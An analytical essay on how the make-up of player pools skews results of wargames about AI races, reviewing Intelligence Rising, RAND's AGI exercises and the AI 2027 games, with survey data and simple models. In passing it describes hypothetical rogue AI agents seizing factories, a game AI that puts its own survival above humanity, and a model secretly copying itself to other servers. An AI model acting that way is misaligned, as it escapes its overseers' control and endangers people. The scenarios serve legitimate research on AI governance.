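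Playing an enemy can also feel like permission to misbehave. In *Playing the Bad Guy is Fun and Infomative!*, the newspaper columnist Bay (2001) describes a week as a member of the enemy's high command in a US Army wargame set in 2015. Bay compares the role to that of a Western outlaw who need not worry about the law. A player who enjoys being the villain may forget that generals, rivals and budgets constrain the real leaders of hostile states.

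RAND, an American research institute, was more selective in its political games of the 1950s. Every player had spent time in the country he represented and knew many members of its ruling groups. Lincoln Bloomfield, whose work at MIT helped to shape modern wargaming, thought knowledgeable foreigners could "often approximate the policy options" another country's leaders would consider, as quoted by the blog A Horse of Peas. But he also warned that Americans tend to assume everyone else shares Western ideas of rationality. Even a player who identifies the same options as a foreign leader may choose a different one.

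Recruiting nationals of the country being played might reduce this problem, but wouldn't remove it. Kertzer's American elites misjudged other Americans, and a Russian academic would still be standing in for a Russian president. To find out how much nationality and expertise matter, organisers would have to run the same crisis many times, with ordinary Americans, regional specialists and nationals playing the same roles.

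### Strict and light role-play

Organisers can also choose how much acting to ask for. In strict role-play, players try to decide as a particular person would, with that person's beliefs and temperament. In light role-play, they represent the interests of a post but use their own judgement. For example, a player might have to protect the president's alliances and chances of re-election without imitating any particular president.

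If we take D as the weight that players give to their own views, the equation suggests how this choice affects the pool's influence. As an invented example, suppose presidents order a strike in 50% of crises of a certain kind, but all the players believe the figure is 80%.

| | Hawkish pool | Dovish pool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would strike if deciding as themselves | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Strike in light role-play (D = 0.9) | 71% | 35% | 36 points |
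| Strike in strict role-play (D = 0.2) | 78% | 70% | 8 points |

Strict role-play nearly eliminates the difference between the pools, but both end up well above the true figure because their players share a mistaken idea of presidents. Agreement between very different pools is therefore weak evidence that either is right. In light role-play, the players' own outlook still shows in the results, so a researcher who knows that the pool is dovish can at least tell which way the results probably lean.

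Strict role-play can also distort treatment effects that would otherwise be accurate even with an unrepresentative pool. Suppose an ally's opposition would reduce support for a strike by 20 points among both presidents and players, but the players believe that presidents ignore allies. With the same weights, light role-play would produce a drop of 18 points and strict role-play a drop of only 4. The players would be acting on their beliefs about how presidents respond, and such beliefs can be quite wrong. Elites, for example, failed to foresee the effect of NATO's endorsement.

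Light role-play, by contrast, works less well when a leader really does respond differently from the players. A brief can supply some of the reasons, such as an election next month, but it can't easily make a cautious student as willing to take risks as a reckless leader. For a question about one unusual leader, strict role-play by people who have studied that leader may be better. Organisers could also give different teams competing descriptions of the leader. Davis and Winnefeld (1983) proposed something similar for automated wargames in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, with alternative versions of the Soviet Union labelled "Ivan 1" and "Ivan 2".

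Some games don't use role-play. In 1962, RAND ran one such game six times, with an American and a Soviet side each planning its forces for the following decade. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compared those plans with the forces the two countries actually built, and attributed the differences mainly to factors such as unforeseen changes in policy and technology. The game was for orientation, not forecasting, so these differences don't make it a failure. But changes in policy often come from new leaders or struggles within a government, and the players had worked out only what followed rationally from given policies and budgets.

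## Who plays in games about the future of AI?

Games about very powerful AI include roles that almost nobody can fill from experience. One player has to be a president who learns that a company has built an AI better at research than its own staff, another has to run that company, and in some games a third plays the AI. The people most willing to spend an afternoon on this already take the prospect of such AI seriously, often because they expect it to go badly. Safety-minded players are those who already regard advanced AI as a grave danger, often through work or training in AI safety or governance. Organisers usually describe their players by occupation, which is only a rough guide to how many were safety-minded.

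### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies that compete to build advanced AI. The designers wanted to explore how AI might plausibly develop and to make players more aware of its catastrophic and existential risks, meaning those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. There are usually four teams, and a game lasts four to five hours. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gives the United States, China, OpenAI and DeepSeek as examples of teams, and Google as one that organisers can add when there are more players. The teams play in turns, and facilitators decide the outcomes of their moves.

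The facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024 and sorted the games by how many of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

| Players | Games |
|---|---|
| Most worked in AI development or governance | 10 |
| Most were training to work in it | 15 |
| At least a couple worked or were training in it | 14 |
| Remaining games | 4 |

People working in the field or entering it were therefore the majority in 25 of the 43 games (58%) and present in at least 39 (91%). Five games took place at conferences of Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity, so these are the games that safety-minded players are most likely to have dominated.

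For the others, it is harder to tell. The category of people working in AI development includes engineers who joined an AI company to build products and may not worry about the technology, and it excludes people from other fields who do worry, such as a concerned retired colonel. Still, people who study AI governance often do so because they think AI is dangerous, so the 15 games with mostly trainees probably included many safety-minded players. The trainees were also new to the field, which made them even less like the ministers and chief executives they portrayed.

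The facilitators report that players were mostly young, affluent and Western, and that many heard about the game by word of mouth. New players recruited this way tend to resemble existing ones, because people recommend the game to friends who are like them. This also limits how much the game can raise awareness, since friends of people who work on AI risk have probably heard of the risk already. A mostly Western pool will contain few people who know the Chinese government well, although China is usually one of the teams. The US Naval War College had a similar problem when its students played the Japanese navy.

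The facilitators also noticed that players had trouble switching between parties, which fits the evidence that people find it hard to portray an outlook unlike their own. Technical people and policy people played differently, so the mix of the two could change a game even if every player worked on AI.

The facilitators mainly conclude that races to build AI are destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on international cooperation. Players reached international agreements but had difficulty making them robust. Every team tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. Disruption to the supply of computer chips slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. American companies and leaders often disagreed about the use of AI in autonomous weapons, but settled these disputes by bargaining over policy or resources. Teams that thought they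 were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leading team from deploying "radically transformative AI". Axios reports that the game's developers have become more concerned about this over time.

Some of these results probably depend little on who played. If a team needs chips to make progress, almost anyone playing it will try to get chips. Whether a team trusts a rival's promise, or bombs a data centre rather than come second, depends much more on the player.

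The facilitators based these conclusions on their experience of running the games, so the conclusions describe recurring patterns rather than measured frequencies. Researchers could learn little about how outsiders play even from an exact tally, because only four of the 29 games lacked a majority of players from the field. If half of all games ended in an agreement, the margin of error on the difference in agreement rates between those four games and the other 25 would be more than 50 percentage points.

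### RAND's Day After exercises

The research institute RAND runs a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Players act as members of the Principals Committee, the body in which cabinet-level officials advise the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, which makes it easier to recruit busy people.

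*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of who played. It describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

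| Players | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Share who were officials | 14% | 23% | 8% | 100% |

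Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, but 11 of them played in the last exercise. Officials made up only 15% of the players in the first three exercises. Nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts, so a cabinet secretary was most likely to be played by someone early in a research career.

Even the officials did not necessarily play their own jobs. Smith and colleagues write that two of the four groups included principals in roles they had directly experienced, but their table shows principals in three groups, perhaps because some principals took unfamiliar roles. The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations, and the current ones were mostly civil servants, with some political appointees and military officers. Deputy secretaries are still stand-ins for cabinet secretaries, but much better ones than junior analysts, because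 they have seen the work up close.

RAND's recruiters began with people whose current or most recent office dealt significantly with AI policy. They then added people from agencies with national security responsibilities that AGI might affect, people recommended by other invitees or RAND's AI experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and done some work on it. They chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI, AI policy or AI's implications for national security. This brought in people from a wide range of departments, including State, Treasury, Commerce and the intelligence agencies.

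It may also have brought in officials who had thought about AI more than most of their colleagues. A real Principals Committee includes the treasury secretary, whether or not he or she is interested in AI. RAND mixed technical experts with less technical policymakers, but it chose the policymakers partly for their interest in AI. An official who is interested in AI might still worry more about China than about safety.

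Smith and colleagues do not report results separately for officials and analysts. They say whether players raised a point in one, two or all of the exercises, but not which ones. In two exercises, for example, players discussed how the public would react and wanted plans for communicating with it. One might expect experienced officials to raise this sooner than analysts, but readers cannot tell whether the officials' session was one of the two. Nor can they tell whether it was the one exercise in which players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks they were counting on.

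Players in all four sessions, including the officials' session, wanted to shut down potentially infected systems and looked for ways to attack the rogue AI. They also thought that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, so think-tank analysts were not the only players to raise the idea of working with China against a rogue AI. But Smith and colleagues seldom count how many players held a view, so most of the officials could have disagreed with a point reported for all four sessions.

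RAND had reasons for reporting the results this way. It wanted to find out which questions, capabilities and plans a government might need, and one perceptive player is enough to add an item to that list. A pool of players with varied experience suits this purpose even if it does not resemble the Principals Committee. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and those changes could have caused a difference between the officials' session and the others.

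One of the clearest results was that players' advice changed with their beliefs about the attacker. When they suspected China, they wanted an assertive response that would also deter action against Taiwan. When they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and when they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. This result is closer to a treatment effect than to an estimate of how forcefully people would respond, although RAND did not randomly assign the beliefs. Hawkish and cautious groups might use different degrees of force, but both would have reason to treat China as a partner once they learned that it was not the attacker.

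The four runs are a small part of the series. According to Rich Girven, who works on the project, RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios by autumn 2025, and policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had contributed more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours per run, that is about 700 places, or 13 to 14 players per run, though some people may have played more than once. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a scenario about an AI-generated virus. The 119 players were senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

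RAND's clearest evidence that players' prior concerns matter comes from Two Moonshots, a scenario about a race with China. China announces a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within a year, and then an American company says it already has and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found over six runs that players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Some players may have chosen a recommendation first and found reasons for it afterwards. But if their concerns came first, RAND's choice of players would affect how often its committees recommend racing.

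RAND asks players only for light role-play, so a safety-minded analyst can play a safety-minded secretary of defence without breaking any rules.

### The exercises behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at all tasks by the end of 2027. In one ending a leading American company and the government race ahead, and in the other they slow down. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, along with trend extrapolation, feedback from more than 100 people and the lead author's experience at OpenAI. The organisers do not separate the influence of the exercises from that of the other sources, but it matters who the players were because their behaviour may have shaped a widely read forecast of what governments will do.

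The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists among past players, but doesn't give numbers for each group. A four-hour exercise works for 8 to 14 people, so 25 exercises would have had between 200 and 350 places. If researchers took most of them, the games largely showed how people inside AI companies think leaders will behave, whereas players drawn mostly from congressional staff would have seen at first hand how slowly Washington works. The organisers have now run more than 30 exercises, and anyone can ask to run one or have the team run it.

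The organisers come mostly from AI safety and forecasting. The executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, did governance research at OpenAI. Thomas Larsen worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded an AI safety advocacy group. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run the exercises, co-founded another AI safety organisation. If the organisers began by inviting people they knew, as is usual for small events, many of the players would have been safety-minded, but we can't tell from these backgrounds whom they invited.

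Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, described playing in one of these exercises. A dozen people took part, including players in the roles of US president and chief of staff. One man played the entire AI safety ecosystem, Adler played the AI, and a facilitator from the AI Futures Project led the game. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became steadily more capable. The organisers had selected players with experience in areas such as AI and national security. Adler already knew the scenario's creators, or at least their work, since the AI Futures Project thanks him for feedback on drafts of *AI 2027*.

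Giving the safety community its own seat in a game with a dozen players builds in the assumption that someone whose job is to argue for caution is always in the room with the president. In a real crisis, the safety community might have to reach the president through a journalist or a junior official. The separate seat does let one safety-minded player argue openly for caution, and it might discourage others from turning the president into a campaigner for AI safety, though the player acting as president may share the same worries.

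Adler hoped that the players' choices would together lead to a peaceful ending. Players can share that hope and still pursue their characters' goals for most of the game. But players who want the game to end well may accept a compromise that the leaders they portray would refuse, even if nobody intends to play unrealistically.

No real decision-maker could be recruited for Adler's role, because superhuman AI of the kind in the scenario does not exist. Adler thought a superintelligence would come up with better plans than a human player could. Dice rolled at the start determined the AI's values, and in this game the AI was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Rolling dice prevents the player from deciding alone whether the AI is friendly, but it does not make the player any cleverer, so a game may understate what a hostile AI could achieve.

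Most of the exercises end with the development of superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. This is partly because play starts at a point in the scenario, April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Sceptical players could have the government ignore the technology but could not stall its development.

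Some versions of the exercise set a government's level of concern in advance instead of leaving it to the player. In "Plan A", the US executive is unusually worried and competent, and leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", China is the worried and competent power, and it also refuses to accept American dominance. In one game of each, humans won easily under Plan A and the AIs won easily under Optimal China, possibly because China has less leverage than the United States. Two games are weak evidence, but differences in how worried the players were are less likely to explain the contrast, because both governments were worried by design.

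### Officials, legislators and executives

Other games have included players much closer to power, but mostly to discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks rather than a race to superintelligence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members, for a total of 45 to 60 officials, compared with 17 in the four Robot Insurgency exercises.

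In the scenario, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against the developer means admitting a failure and accepting political and economic damage. Then a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards appears, and anyone can download it. The players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance.

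The officials were slower to act than the military officers, who strongly preferred to do something. This might be because of their profession, the vagueness of the threat or the exercise's emphasis on discussion. The officials were still stand-ins, since senior civil servants advise ministers and do not have to defend a decision to voters. But they probably know better than most AI researchers how a government behaves when it has to act against a company it has funded.

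On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game for members and staff of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names five of the players: the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul, and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández. In the scenario, China surrounds Taiwan in a huge military exercise in 2027 while hackers attack the American ports, railways and airports that the armed forces would need. The players had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving troops would deter China or provoke it.

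Those are mostly decisions for the president and the executive branch, so the legislators were stand-ins too, though they already knew something about the subject. McCaul told the room that the committee had received extensive briefings on AI, especially on Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and that China was only three to five months behind. McCaul worried about what the wrong people could do with Mythos. A safety-minded player might worry as much about an AI acting outside anyone's control, and could want quite different things from the same game.

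Little is known about what the legislators chose. Reporters received a summary of the scenario but had to leave before play so that players could speak candidly. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) had announced that only the opening statements would be public. This arrangement was sensible for the legislators, who might not want voters to know they had hesitated over Taiwan, but it means that a game with unusually well-placed players gives researchers almost no evidence about how such people decide.

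The AI companies' own leaders are harder to find in these games. The US Army came fairly close to including them on 27 April 2026, when it brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise. They came from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). But a company's head of security does not usually decide whether the company should slow down its research. The Army also wanted to speed up its own use of AI agents for cyber defence, so it had little reason to ask whether anyone should slow down.

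In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held an earlier exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia with more than 50 AI experts from the US government, international government offices and the private sector. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that the agency did not disclose what incident the players faced, which is standard practice for such exercises. An official said only that the exercise explored current threats and how government and companies could share information about them.

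Mixed groups are also common. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The players came from government, academia and business, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation held alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington that April, which drew people from government, industry, academia and think tanks. Conference-goers are easy to recruit, but they have already chosen to spend the day on emerging technology, so their reactions to an AI crisis are unlikely to show how an indifferent minister would react.

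## How does the player pool shape findings on cooperation, racing and caution?

A game played mostly by AI safety researchers can mislead if their views differ from those of the leaders they portray and the difference affects their moves. Surveys show roughly how much the views differ. There is much less evidence on how those views affect play, so part of the argument has to be conditional on how players behave.

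### How far opinions differ

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 people trained or working in machine learning to rate statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives their average ratings.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
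| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, but those of the safety researchers were very different. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven safety researchers, and most had come through the same fellowship in Cambridge. The gap in the first row is too large to be chance even with such a small group, but seven people can't represent the whole field.

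How much worry AI researchers in general express depends heavily on the question they are asked. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked several thousand of them what one thing worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). About 3% named existential risk, 4% keeping AI under control, and 11% malicious use. But in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

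The two results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud. Differences in who chose to respond may also have widened the gap between them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because many of the questions seemed to come from a "doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the remaining respondents would be more worried on average than the people invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that 15% of the people it invited took part, against 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues, but both rates are low enough for selection to be a concern.

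More recent forecasts suggest that a game's premise may narrow the gap between safety-minded players and other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May–June 2026 survey on the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Many safety researchers already expect rapid progress and other experts may not, but a game that ends in superintelligence requires every player to assume it. An ordinary AI researcher who accepts the scenario may therefore play more cautiously than their everyday opinions would suggest.

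National security officials seem more worried about AI than one might guess. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarises a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology ran from April to July 2026. More than half of the respondents put the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they would accept. This group includes people who find the risk just tolerable as well as people who find it intolerable. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, but 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. The respondents are more like the officials RAND invites to its exercises than a typical cabinet.

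*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and found broad support for AI policy in both parties, though only about 2% of the offices contacted took part. The parties have since diverged, at least in Congress. A reporter for the news site NOTUS collected members' public statements on AI and found that Democrats mostly want more safeguards and Republicans mostly favour a hands-off approach. A player pool could therefore misrepresent an American administration through its players' party politics alone, whatever they think about extinction.

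There is little evidence about chief executives. At a Yale summit in 2023, 42% of the chief executives surveyed said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years (Fortune, 2023). By early 2026, two-thirds of the 640 chief executives in a BCG survey ranked AI among their top three priorities, and half thought their jobs depended on getting it right that year (World Economic Forum, 2026). Neither survey sampled the kind of executive portrayed in games about an AI race, since most large companies buy AI rather than build it.

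In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter calling for tools that could slow down automated AI development (first-day count from SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)). The signatories chose themselves, so the letter doesn't show how common their view is in the industry. But it does make it harder to assume that everyone at an AI company is less worried than the people who play AI executives in games.

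The public is more pessimistic about AI than researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a British government survey and found that 28% of the public, but only 9% of researchers, thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The public also widely supports regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a YouGov poll for a campaign group, published in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results*, 73% of Britons favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence. Governments don't necessarily act on these views. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, notes that the British public wanted far stricter rules than its government did.

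Students, the most common stand-ins, may be less worried about AI than voters are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023. Harvard undergraduates are not typical students, and views may have changed in the year between the surveys, but students are clearly not interchangeable with AI safety researchers.

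Safety-minded players differ from other groups much more in how seriously they take catastrophe than in wanting rules for AI. Many other groups might well vote to regulate too, but most probably would not treat extinction as the main issue from the first turn.

### From opinions to moves

In the simplest case, these opinions affect a game because players bring their own caution to their roles. A researcher who would pause AI development if given the power may do so when playing the president. This increases the caution that the organisers report.

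Safety-minded researchers may have a low opinion of AI executives. When asked to play one, they may cut the safety budget and lie to the regulator because they expect executives to behave that way, which increases racing in the game. Their own caution may pull their play in the other direction. Whether a safety-minded pool makes a game look too peaceful or too reckless overall depends on which tendency is stronger, and the players' opinions alone aren't enough to determine that.

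The two tendencies might also affect different roles. Players who sympathise with governments and distrust companies could make their presidents too careful and their executives too reckless in the same game. The average amount of racing might then be about right even though the conflict between governments and companies is badly exaggerated, much as people exaggerate the difference between liberals and conservatives when they imitate both.

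*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes behavior that could be a result of who was playing. In Intelligence Rising, the teams that played technology companies generally raced one another, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. The published pattern fits two explanations. The players may have been caricaturing executives, or they may have learned by playing the role that a company under competitive pressure has good reason to talk about safety and spend its money on speed.

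Players' knowledge affects the findings, as well as their attitudes. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek things like self-preservation because they help it reach that goal. If a game includes a warning sign, such as a model that has quietly copied itself to another company's servers, a safety researcher will recognise it at once and call for a shutdown, whereas a minister may take it for a software fault. A game with safety researchers playing the ministers will therefore understate how long a government takes to notice the danger.

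This can distort a treatment effect too. If the organisers vary whether an adviser explains what the copying means, the explanation will hardly change the behaviour of players who already knew. The organisers could conclude that expert advice has little effect, though it might greatly affect a real cabinet.

Some beliefs go unquestioned because all the players share them. A sceptical finance minister might ask whether the rival programme is really as advanced as players were told in the briefing, or why a company should spend billions on a system that may not work. Players who all expect AGI within a few years are less likely to ask. If the facilitators hold the same belief, nobody present will correct it. Unlike caution or caricature, shared beliefs don't typically push results in one direction. They can lead to racing if players believe China will never keep an agreement, or to treaties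 if players believe everybody loses a race.

Player pools also change over time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players in later games knew more about AI risk and portrayed their roles more confidently than players in earlier ones. If agreements became more common over those four years, the cause might be this change in the players, so the trend alone would not show that cooperation was getting easier.

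### Four teams and a pause

How much the pool matters depends on which result the organisers report. Suppose a game has four teams, and each independently favours a pause in AI development with probability p. All four favour it with probability p⁴, and at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. The last two rows of the table assume that in half of the games, three of the teams instead adopt the view of whichever team speaks first.

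| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four favour a pause | 1% | 13% | 66% |
| At least one favours a pause | 76% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| All four, when teams often follow the first speaker | 15% | 36% | 78% |
| At least one, when teams often follow the first speaker | 53% | 79% | 95% |

When teams decide independently, the chance of unanimous agreement is very sensitive to the player pool. If each of four real leaders would want a pause with probability 0.6, and each of four players with probability 0.9, the players will all agree in about two-thirds of games and the leaders in about one in eight. A researcher who treated the games as a forecast would overestimate the chance of agreement by a factor of five, although each player was only one and a half times as likely as a leader to want a pause.

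The finding that at least one player champions safety is more robust but less interesting, because even a fairly unconcerned pool produces a champion in three games out of four. If someone argues for a pause in every game of a series, that is weak evidence about whether the players were unusually cautious or whether leaders would ever agree to a pause. Designers can also guarantee a champion by giving the safety community its own seat, as in the exercise Adler described.

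A requirement of unanimity can also distort a treatment effect, as majority voting did in the earlier example of officials and students. Suppose that evidence of danger raises each team's p by 0.1 in any pool. The chance of unanimous agreement then rises by about 2 percentage points in a pool that starts at 0.3, but by about 25 in one that starts at 0.8. Organisers with safety-minded players might conclude that clear evidence of danger makes a pause much more likely, while organisers with indifferent players might conclude that it makes almost no difference.

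Real teams influence one another, and the table's last two rows show one consequence. When teams often follow the first speaker, unanimous agreement is about five times as common at a p of 0.9 as at 0.3, compared with about eighty times when teams decide independently. The presence of a champion then becomes more informative, because in some games nobody dissents from a first speaker who wants to race.

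A team that favours a pause may still refuse to sign if it doubts that the other teams will comply. If each of the four teams has enough trust to sign only 80% of the time, the chance of agreement when p is 0.9 falls from 66% to 27%. A safety-minded pool could mislead here too, because players who know one another from a small field may trust one another more than the US government trusts China's. But a shared background evidently doesn't remove the problem, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that deception was common in Intelligence Rising even after teams had agreed to slow down.

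### When cautious players race

Organisers might try to use an unrepresentative pool as evidence about real leaders. They could argue that if even people who fear AI end up racing when they play leaders, then real leaders, who fear it less, would surely race at least as much. This argument doesn't require any officials to take part in the game.

If players act on their own preferences, their caution reduces racing, so the amount observed is a minimum for less cautious people in the same position. This inference fails if players act out a stereotype of the role. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety-minded players would race in 30% of games if they decided as themselves but believe that executives race in 90%, while real executives would race in 50%. As before, D is the weight that players give to their own views.

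In light role-play, where players give their own views a weight (D) of 0.9, they race in 36% of games. This is a valid minimum for the executives' rate, which is 50%. In strict role-play, where D is 0.2, players race in 78% of games, so treating their rate as a minimum would overstate how often executives race. With these figures, the players' rate is a valid minimum only if D is at least two-thirds.

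In RAND's game about a race with China, players' recommendations matched their own worries, which gives some reason to think they drew on their own views. But RAND asks for only light role-play, and its players advised a president, whom safety researchers may find easier to sympathise with than a chief executive. Racing by teams that play companies is weaker evidence, because those teams are the most likely to act out a stereotype.

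Even when everyone plays sincerely, players who fear advanced AI often have reasons to race, because they usually also believe that it is possible, powerful and fairly near. A safety researcher who expects AGI within three years and doubts that a rival would handle it responsibly may feel obliged to get there first, while a minister who thinks AGI is hype will not risk much to do so. In Field's survey, safety researchers were the group most inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The same people did not necessarily hold both views, but a pool selected for believing in AGI may contain people who hold each.

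Safety-minded players may be more convinced than real leaders that AGI is close, so they could race more than those leaders would, even if role-play had no effect on their choices. Organisers can reduce this problem by writing a scenario that leaves no doubt that AGI is close, because a sceptical minister would then have the same reason to race. The result would apply only to leaders who had been convinced, and convincing them may be the hardest part of the real situation.

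Players also don't face the constraints that real leaders do. A player can double a company's spending on speed by announcing it, but a real chief executive has to find the chips and engineers and persuade a board. Cautious players might therefore race more in a game than reckless people would if they ran a real company.

### Would anyone in the seat race?

If racing comes mainly from the situation players are in, the choice of players matters less. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that it does in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative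 expected value, but the firms still race.

That can be rational, as a simpler example with invented figures shows. Suppose rivals are certain to build AGI, with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every firm would lose 400 units in a catastrophe, whether or not it took part. One more firm is deciding whether to join. Joining would raise the chance of catastrophe to 32%, but if there is no catastrophe, the firm would have a one in four chance of a prize worth 100 units.

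- If the firm stays out, it expects to lose 0.30 × 400 = 120.
- If it joins, it expects to lose 0.32 × 400 = 128 and to gain 0.68 × 0.25 × 100 = 17, a net loss of 111.

So the firm joins the race. It would lose nothing if nobody built AGI, and would be far better off, but it can't bring that about alone. The sensible policy for such a firm is to race while asking the government to stop everyone. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms calling for industry-wide rules need not be acting out of public spirit, since common constraints relieve them of the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

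Outlook still matters in this example. If the player running the firm put the harm of a catastrophe above 850 units, more than twice the original figure, the extra two percentage points of risk would outweigh the prize and the firm would stay out. The firm would also stay out at the original figure if joining raised the risk to 40% instead of 32%. The decision depends on how much players think their own restraint would reduce the danger. Someone who thinks it would make no difference has no reason to hold back, however frightened they are. This may be why safety-minded players sometimes race, and why they might disagree about whether to.

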